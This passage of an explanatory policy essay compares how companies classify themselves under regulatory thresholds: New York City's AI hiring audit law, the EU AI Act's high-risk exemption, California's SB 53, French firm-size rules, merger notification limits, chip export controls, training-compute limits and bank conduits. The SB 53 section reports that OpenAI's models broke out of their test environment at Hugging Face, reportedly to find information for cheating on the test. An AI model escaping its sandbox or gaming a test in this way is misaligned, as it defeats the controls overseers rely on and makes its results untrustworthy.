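Some changes in the rulemaking went against employers. The second draft counted software as AI only if its makers had refined it with certain statistical methods. The department removed that condition in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), expressly to expand the definition. It also added that an employer needs an audit even if it uses the tool only for an early screening of résumés. However, the department did not restore the words "or modify".

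Under the rule about weight, a small change in how much a score counts can determine whether an employer needs an audit. Suppose an employer combines a software score with an interview and a work sample, and never uses the score to overrule the other two. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 34 percent and the others for 33 percent each, but not if all three count equally, because the score then no longer outweighs the others. With only one other criterion, the score can count for 49 percent and still fall outside the law. Yet a score that counts for 11 percent falls under the law if nine other criteria count for slightly less than 10 percent each. The rule depends on how the tool ranks among the criteria, which is a poor guide to how much it affects the decision.

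Employers' lawyers quickly noticed this. Proskauer's *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* advised that the law probably did not cover a tool whose output was neither the only nor the most significant factor in a decision. Gibson Dunn (2023) said the final rule appeared to let employers use a tool without an audit outside the three situations it lists. Two employers can therefore buy identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process, and applicants cannot check that description.

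### Few audits, but no proof of violations

*Null Compliance* tested how much a job applicant could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

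The researchers drew the sample at random from a list made up largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little information about shops or warehouses. The list also included employers that an earlier search had identified, some because they had already posted audits, which may have raised the rate. On the other hand, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. They also missed at least two audits, which the researchers learned about when they wrote to the employers.

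The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, or it might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, be waiting for an auditor, or be withholding an audit it has paid for. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer had to publish anything. They could count employers that complied but could not calculate a violation rate. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some were probably right. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere, and another published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

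In the audits that employers did publish, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators traditionally begin to suspect discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. These findings are what one would expect if employers publish mainly good results, though the researchers stress that their data cannot prove it.

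Employers have a reason to withhold bad results. Local Law 144 does not require a minimum impact ratio, but a low one could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. The city's maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and the researchers note that a federal case can cost much more. An employer that accepts that the law applies to it therefore has to pay an auditor and may also be giving its opponents evidence to use in court.

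### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The department relied mostly on complaints, but according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

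Better hotline staff would solve only part of the problem. Applicants usually learn from the employer's notice that software has assessed them, and an employer sends the notice only if it has decided that the law applies. If an employer wrongly decides that the law doesn't apply, the applicants best placed to complain are unlikely to find out.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 had published audits, so neither review could catch an employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt.

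The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is a weak defense, because an agency that rarely looks for violations and does not receive most complaints will have little evidence either way. The lack of resources is a more serious one, because the department would have to inspect many employers' hiring procedures to find those that had misjudged their status. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had found.

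Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect the department to be more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. But that forecast is about the department's work in general, and the definition of a covered tool leaves employers as much room as before to classify their own tools.

### The EU's exemption for listed systems

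The EU's AI Act starts from a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. It treats AI systems for these uses as high-risk, and their providers, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. (A separate rule covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.)

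Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. Software that spots duplicate job applications could qualify. But a system can never be exempt if it profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, for example by predicting how well they will work. Software that scores applicants will therefore usually be high-risk in the EU even if the employer gives the score little weight, whereas in New York the employer can avoid the audit by reducing that weight.

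The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning before it sells the system and show the document to national authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database, with the ground for the exemption and a short summary of its reasons. The authorities can reassess the system later and fine the provider if they find that it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

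Lawmakers argued over this exemption for more than a year. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal treated every system on the list as high-risk. National governments wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The European Parliament preferred a test of significant risk, but would have made providers notify an authority, which would have had three months to object. In 2023 more than a hundred civil society groups called for a return to the original list, arguing that companies would have an incentive to declare their own systems safe. Parliament's legal office also criticized the exemption, partly because it would create legal uncertainty. The final law does not require providers to wait for an authority's answer. In exchange, it requires registration and includes the rule on profiling.

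The Act leaves a lot of room for honest disagreement about classification. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under a draft of the Act. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent not, and could not tell for the other 40 percent. The draft did not yet include the final exemption. appliedAI also works with industry, so it had some interest in showing that the rules were unclear. Still, a provider with a borderline system could have defended either answer. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026 but missed the deadline.

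In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempt systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU technology law. Providers would still have had to document their reasons, but an authority can request a document only if it knows the system exists. The EU's data protection authorities warned that the change would encourage providers to claim the exemption without good grounds. In May 2026 Parliament and the national governments agreed to keep public registration and to postpone the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027. There is no evidence yet of how often providers will claim the exemption or how often their claims will be justified.

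### What counts as an incident in California

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds leave less room for interpretation than the word "substantially" in New York City's law. Developers have more discretion in deciding which risks are catastrophic and which incidents they must report than in deciding whether the law covers them.

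The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, and it doesn't count losses in share value as property damage.

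California law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law defines four kinds of incident, and the breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not clearly fit any of them.

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No reported injury |
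| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Debatable |

The main missing element was physical harm. The fourth kind doesn't require it, and OpenAI's models did get out of their test environment, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on the test. But breaking through a security barrier isn't necessarily deception. Under SB 53, the developer first judges whether there was deception and whether the event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the breach even though Politico reported that it fell outside the law's disclosure rules, according to The Next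 Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Lawmakers added the harm requirement deliberately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes they had made to address opponents' concerns. One limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those "that actually result in harm". Others raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Lawmakers also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, but the legislature can ignore them.

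These changes narrowed the law before it took effect, so they were not a response to any developer's test results. There was also a case for them, since a duty to report every loss of control could overwhelm a new office with reports of minor events. But an incident that harms nobody can still reveal a serious danger, as the breach at Hugging Face did within a year of the bill's passage.

### OpenAI's request to widen the law

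On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The definition does not require actual harm, so it would probably have covered OpenAI's own breach. It would not cover a model that attacked only its developer's systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger security rules to stop models from getting around internal controls.

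OpenAI's request for more regulation from California met with some suspicion because the company had fought an earlier state bill and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the new duties could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned California's governor that young companies often cannot absorb such costs. Business Insider reporter Pranav Dixit suggested that OpenAI was also advertising how powerful its unreleased models were while taking credit for slowing them down.

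The objection about rivals is plausible, because OpenAI had already begun paying for extensive monitoring and would lose less from a requirement than a company that had not. How much the requirement would hurt small companies depends on whether it applied to every developer above the computing limit or only to those with high revenue. The proposal could serve OpenAI's interests and still be good, and Kimura himself allowed that the protections might be necessary. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex in February, mocked its account of its past support for SB 53. But he welcomed the request, because many policymakers still do not realize that a model can be dangerous before its release.

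OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep monitoring models in training if lawmakers did not act.

### The case for narrow definitions

The three laws give companies different reasons to classify honestly.

| | New York City | EU | California |
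|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies first | The employer | The provider | The developer |
| Who can check | The city department, mostly after complaints | National authorities, after the system is on sale | The attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services reviews reported incidents |
| Cost of a wrong answer | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation |
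| Record of a decision that no duty applies | None required | Internal document and database entry | None required for an incident the developer considers unreportable |

California requires some record of decisions about models. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and must send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. The gap is in the record of decisions about incidents. Members of the public can also report incidents, but outsiders seldom know what happens inside a developer's test environment.

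A broader definition is not always better. Local Law 144 excludes calculators, spreadsheets and junk mail filters by name, and nobody would benefit from auditing them for bias. The EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks has a similar purpose. Broad disclosure rules can also make important information harder to find. The Cornell students often had trouble telling bias audits from privacy notices, diversity reports and financial audits on the same websites, and only 31 percent of the documents they flagged as possible bias audits were bias audits.

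Regulators' limited capacity is a good reason to reduce the number of cases they must examine closely, but companies should still have to leave a record. Officials needn't spend time on a database entry until they have a reason to look at it, and they can use the list of exempt systems to decide where to look. *Null Compliance* recommends something similar for New York, with a common repository of audits and a definition based on what the software does. The law would then cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer said it gave the result. This would bring in more employers, including some whose software hardly affects whom they hire, but employers would have much less room to argue that they were exempt.

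The argument about small firms is harder to settle. Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on a start-up than on Google, and Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it spared smaller companies that were less likely to build powerful models. But business groups that wanted the bill amended, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, argued that its revenue limit made it too narrow. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a highly capable model with relatively few resources, as evidence that a small developer can create the same risks as a large one. Their members include large companies that would rather not be the only ones regulated, but the governor's expert group had made the same point about DeepSeek.

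## Staying just under a number: firm sizes, merger values, chips and training runs

A numerical limit leaves less to argue about than a word like "substantially", but it also lets firms see exactly how small a change would be enough to escape it. A firm with 49 employees differs little from one with 50, yet it may have far fewer duties. Numerical limits also help researchers, because if many firms avoid one, the avoidance can show up in statistics even when nobody can prove it in a single case.

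### How to measure bunching

According to Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016), economists first used the standard method in research on taxes and now apply it to regulation and much else. The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!* explains the steps. A researcher counts the cases at each size and sets aside a window around the limit, where people may have adjusted their behavior. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the cases outside the window and extends it across the window to estimate how many cases there would be without the limit.

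Suppose the curve predicts 500 firms with 49 employees and 480 with 50, but the actual counts are 800 and 250. That is 300 more firms than expected just below the limit and 230 fewer just above it. The other 70 extra firms would presumably have had slightly more than 50 employees.

The method assumes that people move in only one direction, that they move only a short way, and that the curve would be smooth without the limit. The last assumption often fails because people like round numbers. In his *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), the economist Thomas Wollmann counted 293 US mergers valued at exactly $50 million, but only 31 in the four nearest $100,000 bands. A cluster of cases at a $50 million limit would therefore prove little, though it would be more convincing if it moved when the limit did.

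### Forty-nine employees in France

Many French labor laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In the years economists have studied most, a firm that reached 50 had to set up a works council (an elected body representing employees), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Collective dismissals were also more expensive for firms above the threshold.

In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of these laws from the tax records of all French firms between 1995 and 2007, about 2.2 million firms a year. The number of firms dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees reported the same number two years running, compared with 4 percent of those with 47 and 2 percent of those with 52.

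To estimate the cost of this pattern, they used a model in which better managers run larger firms and the laws act like a tax on labor that begins with the 50th employee. Without such a tax, firm sizes should follow a power law, which is a straight line when firm size and the number of firms are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The French line has a bulge just below 50 employees and a valley that ends at about 59, after which it is straight again but lower. This downward shift matters most for the estimate because it suggests that larger firms pay an extra cost for every worker and stay smaller as a result.

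Garicano and colleagues estimate that the laws cost manufacturers the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss to society at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Most of the larger figure comes from unemployment, because French wages do not fall enough to offset the cost. The estimates depend on how quickly a firm's returns diminish as it grows. The baseline value for this comes from earlier research, and with other values the implied tax ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 percent.

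Even the highest of these figures would not show that the laws are excessive, since the study does not measure their benefits. Garicano and colleagues (2017) make this point themselves in *Size-based regulations and firm growth*, and add that firms have other ways to stay below 50 employees, such as employing fewer part-timers or splitting into several legal entities.

### Staying small or only reporting it

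Employers report the headcount in these tax records themselves. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculated it from social security records, which list every employee's job and hours. The paper used the same definition of size as the tax form, and the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

They then compared the two figures for each firm. Only 10 to 20 percent of firms had reported exactly the recalculated number, even at sizes where they had nothing to gain from an error, so many of the mistakes must be innocent. But the share that reported too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent around the limit. The share that left out exactly one employee jumped at a true size of 50, the share that left out exactly two jumped at 51, and so on. Each of these errors gives a reported size of 49, a pattern that careless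 counting would not produce.

A false headcount on the tax form carries little risk. It generally does not change the tax bill, so tax inspectors have no reason to check it. Errors in the social security declarations can bring heavy fines, as Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) note in the policy brief *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees?*

A false headcount helps a firm avoid having a works council, even though the labor code measures size in full-time equivalents, because outsiders cannot calculate that measure. A union looking for firms that should have a works council can see only the reported headcount, which is public. Until 2016, only an auditor appointed by the works council was entitled to all the information needed for the calculation, and a firm avoiding the rule would have no works council to appoint one. Accordingly, the share of firms with a works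 council jumps from about 25 to 60 percent when reported size reaches 50, but not when actual size does.

Enforcement could also take years. In one dispute over profit sharing, the employer's auditor counted 49.98 workers in November 2004, while the works council's auditor counted 50.31. France's highest civil court settled the matter in 2017.

These findings explain the peak at 49 well, but they don't settle how much the laws cost. Garicano and colleagues also got similar estimates from payroll data, because the estimates rely mainly on the lower number of firms at all sizes above 50. But more than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had filed no report of a works council election, and a firm that ignores a duty does not bear its full cost. Askenazy and colleagues also found that firms reporting 49 employees grew about as fast as those reporting 50. Firms above the limit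 earned less profit, but much of the difference went to their workers.

Tax records look the same whether firms stay below 50 workers or only report that they do, but the government should respond differently in each case. If firms refuse to hire a 50th worker, the law is reducing employment, and a higher or more gradual limit may help. If they hire the worker and report 49, raising the limit would mostly excuse firms that already ignore the law, and checking payrolls would do more good.

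### Mergers too small to report

In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust authorities of a large merger and wait before completing it. Congress introduced this rule in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 because rivals had been merging quietly, knowing that a court would find it hard to separate them later. Companies can complete small mergers without telling the authorities, but those mergers are still illegal if they harm competition.

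In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for merger notification from about $15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still required notification, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Changes in the economy alone should have affected all these groups similarly.

| Newly exempt mergers, yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
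|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 |

Companies completed about 324 more mergers between competitors each year than the comparison predicted. When Wollmann left out deals above $150 million, which are a poor benchmark for small ones, the increase was roughly 20 percent. Before 2001, the authorities blocked only about 13 mergers of any size each year, so few of these additional mergers would have ended in court under the old limit. The prospect of a review had apparently been enough to discourage many of them.

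More mergers are not necessarily harmful. Stapp (2019) objected in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that Wollmann's study identifies competitors by broad industry codes, which can be 10 or 100 times as large as the markets firms compete in. For example, two funeral homes a thousand miles apart have the same code. Companies may also have gone ahead with harmless mergers because they no longer had to pay for a review. Wollmann had acknowledged that he could not use his data to weigh the harm against the savings.

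His later study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, partly answers the objection, because local dialysis markets are easy to identify. Patients need treatment several times a week and choose clinics near home. When an acquisition would have greatly reduced local competition, the authorities forced a sale in up to 90 percent of cases if they had been notified, and almost never if the deal was exempt. After exempt acquisitions of this kind, patients' survival rate fell from 86 to 84 percent. Wollmann estimates that reviewing every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have brought benefits of $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million, but he leaves out the companies' own costs. A deal's price is also an especially poor guide to harm in dialysis, since a clinic worth a few million dollars may be the only competitor in town.

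Wollmann did not look for bunching at $50 million, partly because it is a round number and partly because the Act forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification. But since 2005 the limit has risen with national income, so it is now rarely a round number. In February 2026 it rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million, according to Haynes Boone's *Updated HSR Thresholds Take Effect With Status of HSR Form in Limbo* (2026).

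The value above which US mergers must be reported to regulators changes every year, which makes avoidance easier to detect. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found more mergers than expected just below the limit between 2001 and 2019. The excess moved with the limit every year. There was no excess just below the following year's limit, or among hotel and real estate deals, which never have to be reported.

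The contracts suggest that buyers kept deals under the threshold by paying less upfront and more often promising payments that depended on later results, which gave them more discretion over the stated value. They also more often kept the target's chief executive on, which may explain why sellers accepted a lower price. Rivals' share prices rose after such deals between competitors, as one would expect if investors foresaw weaker competition.

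Companies can also avoid publishing a merger's value. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann found that about 60 percent of mergers had no published value. After 2001, these mergers became almost 50 percent more common relative to those with a published value, and mergers between competitors increased at least as sharply among them. Studies of bunching can't include deals without a published value, so they will miss some of the avoidance.

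### Chips designed for the limit

Export controls on AI chips provide the clearest case of a company designing a product to stay under a regulatory threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to sell the most powerful chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip handles.

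Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a link speed of 400. It later made the same change to the more powerful H100 and called the result the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | License under the 2022 rule? | License under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
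| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia slowed the links rather than falsely reporting that it had, but the change did little to keep Chinese developers from training advanced models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and designed its software around the slower links.

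In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about links, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a license. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, customers could have bought many small chips that each scored below 4,800 and combined them. A chip with a density of at least 5.92 needed a license if it scored at least 1,600. For less powerful data center chips, sellers had to notify the government in advance if the chip scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

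Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Both figures were just under the lower limits, so Nvidia did not even have to give notice. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day".

The H20 was a larger concession than the A800. It calculates at about 15 percent of the H100's speed, which makes it much worse for training. But it reads its memory about a fifth faster, and memory speed often determines how fast a chip can run a finished model. The rule did not cover memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, but in July the government said it would grant licenses.

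In January 2026 the government itself relaxed the controls. It kept the license requirement but replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, falls within those limits. President Trump had announced a month earlier that he would allow its sale to China, so the new limits seem to have followed from a decision about that chip. Chips are unusual in that outsiders can check them against the limits using published specifications.

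### What counts as training

Laws on AI models use a different measure, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

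Developers can estimate the number of operations used to train an ordinary language model by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's limit and below California's.

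Both laws count more than the first long training run. California's law includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. The EU also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, which California's text does not mention. This difference could matter if a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, because the small model gains some of the large one's ability with much less training of its own.

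Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations.

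A third of the original computation is a high limit. DeepSeek mainly used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons through problems before it answers. It put the cost of that step at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3. If computation was roughly proportional to cost, the step took about a twentieth as much as training V3 did. An outside company making the same change would have stayed far below a third, even though the change greatly improved the model's mathematics and coding. The Commission chose a high limit because thousands of companies fine-tune models for harmless purposes such as answering customers' questions.

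Neither law counts the computation people use to run a finished model. Yet a model often does better if it reasons for longer, as Gemini 3 did in its Deep Think mode, or makes many attempts and picks the best. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much computation people use to run them.

Better training methods weaken a fixed limit too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations three years later using less than a twentieth as many. More models cross the limit as developers spend more, but a model below it can be much more capable than the ones lawmakers had in mind.

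The EU has some protection against this. The Commission can designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk, and a provider above the limit can argue that its model does not pose one. The limit is therefore a less sharp cutoff than the French one, though a developer below it still has no automatic duty to notify anyone.

### No known case of a training run held below a limit

No public evidence shows that a developer has kept a training run below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid a legal duty, and a smaller run is not in itself a sign of avoidance. Some well-known models are below the EU's limit, including DeepSeek's V3 at roughly 3 × 10^24, but DeepSeek had a more obvious reason to use less computation, because export controls restricted its supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to quick gains from work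 after the initial training.

Leading developers also have strong reasons to exceed the limits. Larger training runs have usually produced better models, and complying with SB 53 is a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. The incentive to stay under a limit should be stronger for a smaller company whose training run would otherwise come close to 10^25 operations, especially if stopping slightly early would give it much the same product.

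This kind of avoidance would be very hard to detect. The French studies covered millions of firms, whereas Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. Many developers do not publish their totals, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Estimates that rough cannot distinguish a run of 9 × 10^24 operations from one of 1.1 × 10^25, so even deliberate bunching could look like chance.

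Outsiders also could not easily tell whether a developer had used fewer operations in a training run or only reported fewer. The developer counts its own operations and decides how to treat abandoned experiments, synthetic data and later training. Askenazy and colleagues could check French employers' figures against social security records, but no comparable public record exists for training runs.

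## Banks that moved risk outside their capital rules

Banks publish audited accounts and admit government examiners, so regulators can check far more about a bank than outsiders can about an AI training run. Yet by 2007 large American and European banks held little or no capital against the risk they bore on about a trillion dollars of assets, and most of their regulators had allowed it. In 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed with more than $200 billion in assets, which was below the threshold for stricter regulation that its chief executive had asked Congress to raise.

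### Why the type of guarantee mattered

A bank pays for its loans partly with deposits and other borrowing and partly with capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money. When borrowers default, the shareholders lose first, and depositors are safe as long as the losses don't exceed the capital. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so capital is expensive, and a bank left to itself will tend to hold too little. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

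Under the first Basel accord, which an international committee of bank supervisors agreed on in 1988, a bank needed capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. An ordinary business loan had a weight of 100 percent, so a $100 loan required $8 of capital. Safer assets had lower weights.

A guarantee of someone else's debt is a promise rather than a loan, so regulators first converted it into an equivalent amount of loans. In the United States, a credit guarantee, under which the bank pays even if the underlying loans go bad, counted in full. A liquidity guarantee, meant to cover a temporary shortage of cash, counted for half its value if it ran for more than a year and for nothing if it ran for a year or less. Liquidity guarantees counted for less because lending for a few weeks against sound assets is safer than insuring them against default. But the rules treated the two contracts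 very differently even though a good lawyer could make them almost identical.

### How a conduit worked

Banks exploited the notch with asset-backed commercial paper conduits. A bank set up a conduit, a legally separate company that only held financial assets. The conduit bought loans or securities that typically took three to five years to pay off. It raised the money by selling commercial paper, or short-term debt, mostly for 30 days or less and mainly to money market funds. When the paper matured, the conduit sold new paper to repay the old. The bank promised to repay investors in full if the conduit could not find new buyers, and in return it collected a fee or kept the conduit's profits.

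The conduit borrowed short and lent long, as a bank does. It had almost no capital of its own, so its investors relied on the sponsoring bank.

To qualify as a liquidity guarantee, the promise had to lapse if the conduit's assets were in default. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain how banks ensured that this condition had almost no effect. Most contracts defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in late payments past a set limit, and both usually happen slowly. Half the commercial paper outstanding at any time matured within about 28 days. Investors who heard bad news could decline to buy more, and the bank had to repay them before the assets counted as in default.

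### A billion dollars of loans under the 2004 rule

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debt in similar vehicles, American accounting standard-setters told banks to put many conduits back on their balance sheets, which would have raised the banks' capital requirements. The four federal banking agencies responded with a rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (Federal Register, 2004), that permanently let banks leave those assets out of the risk-weighted total. It also introduced the first capital requirement for short-term liquidity guarantees.

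For $1 billion of business loans with a risk weight of 100 percent, the requirements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Amount counted | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Loans held directly by the bank | $1 billion | $80 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $1 billion | $80 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee for more than a year | $500 million | $40 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee for a year or less, before the rule | Nothing | Nothing |
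| The same, as the agencies proposed in 2003 | $200 million | $16 million |
| The same, under the final rule | $100 million | $8 million |

Many banks also insured a conduit against the first 5 or 10 percent of its losses. If the bank in the last row had added a 10 percent credit guarantee, it would have needed $8 million of capital for that guarantee and $7.2 million for the remaining 90 percent of the loans. The total of $15.2 million is still less than a fifth of what the same loans required on its balance sheet.

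The rule had mixed effects for the banks, tightening one requirement and keeping another from tightening. The agencies acknowledged that liquidity guarantees carried credit risk, but they halved their proposed charge to 10 percent after commenters called it too high in seven of the 13 letters. The commenters pointed to low past losses, and one warned that American banks would be at a disadvantage to foreign ones. The agencies also cited their examiners' finding that 10 percent was closer to the capital banks set aside internally for these guarantees.

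Past losses and the banks' internal figures were evidence about danger, which is the right sort of reason for a lower capital charge. However, the losses came from years in which investors had never pulled out of the whole market at once, and the figures came from the banks that would be subject to the charge.

The agencies did refuse some requests. They would not let each bank devise its own test of which assets a guarantee could cover. They also kept conduit assets in the leverage ratio whenever accounting rules put those assets on the balance sheet. The leverage ratio is a cruder requirement that compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights.

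Banks also found a way around the accounting rules, which let a bank keep a conduit off its balance sheet if someone else bore most of the expected loss (the probability of default multiplied by the loss if it happens). The expected loss on highly rated assets was tiny, so a bank could sell notes covering it, worth by one estimate about $1 million for every $1 billion of assets, and remain responsible for nearly all further losses. Acharya and colleagues report that Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper and was left with less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

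### Who lost money when investors left

Acharya and colleagues collected ratings reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009, records of individual commercial paper sales, and the accounts of 126 large banks. The market for this paper stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing again in late 2004, after the agencies had confirmed the exemption. The amount outstanding doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

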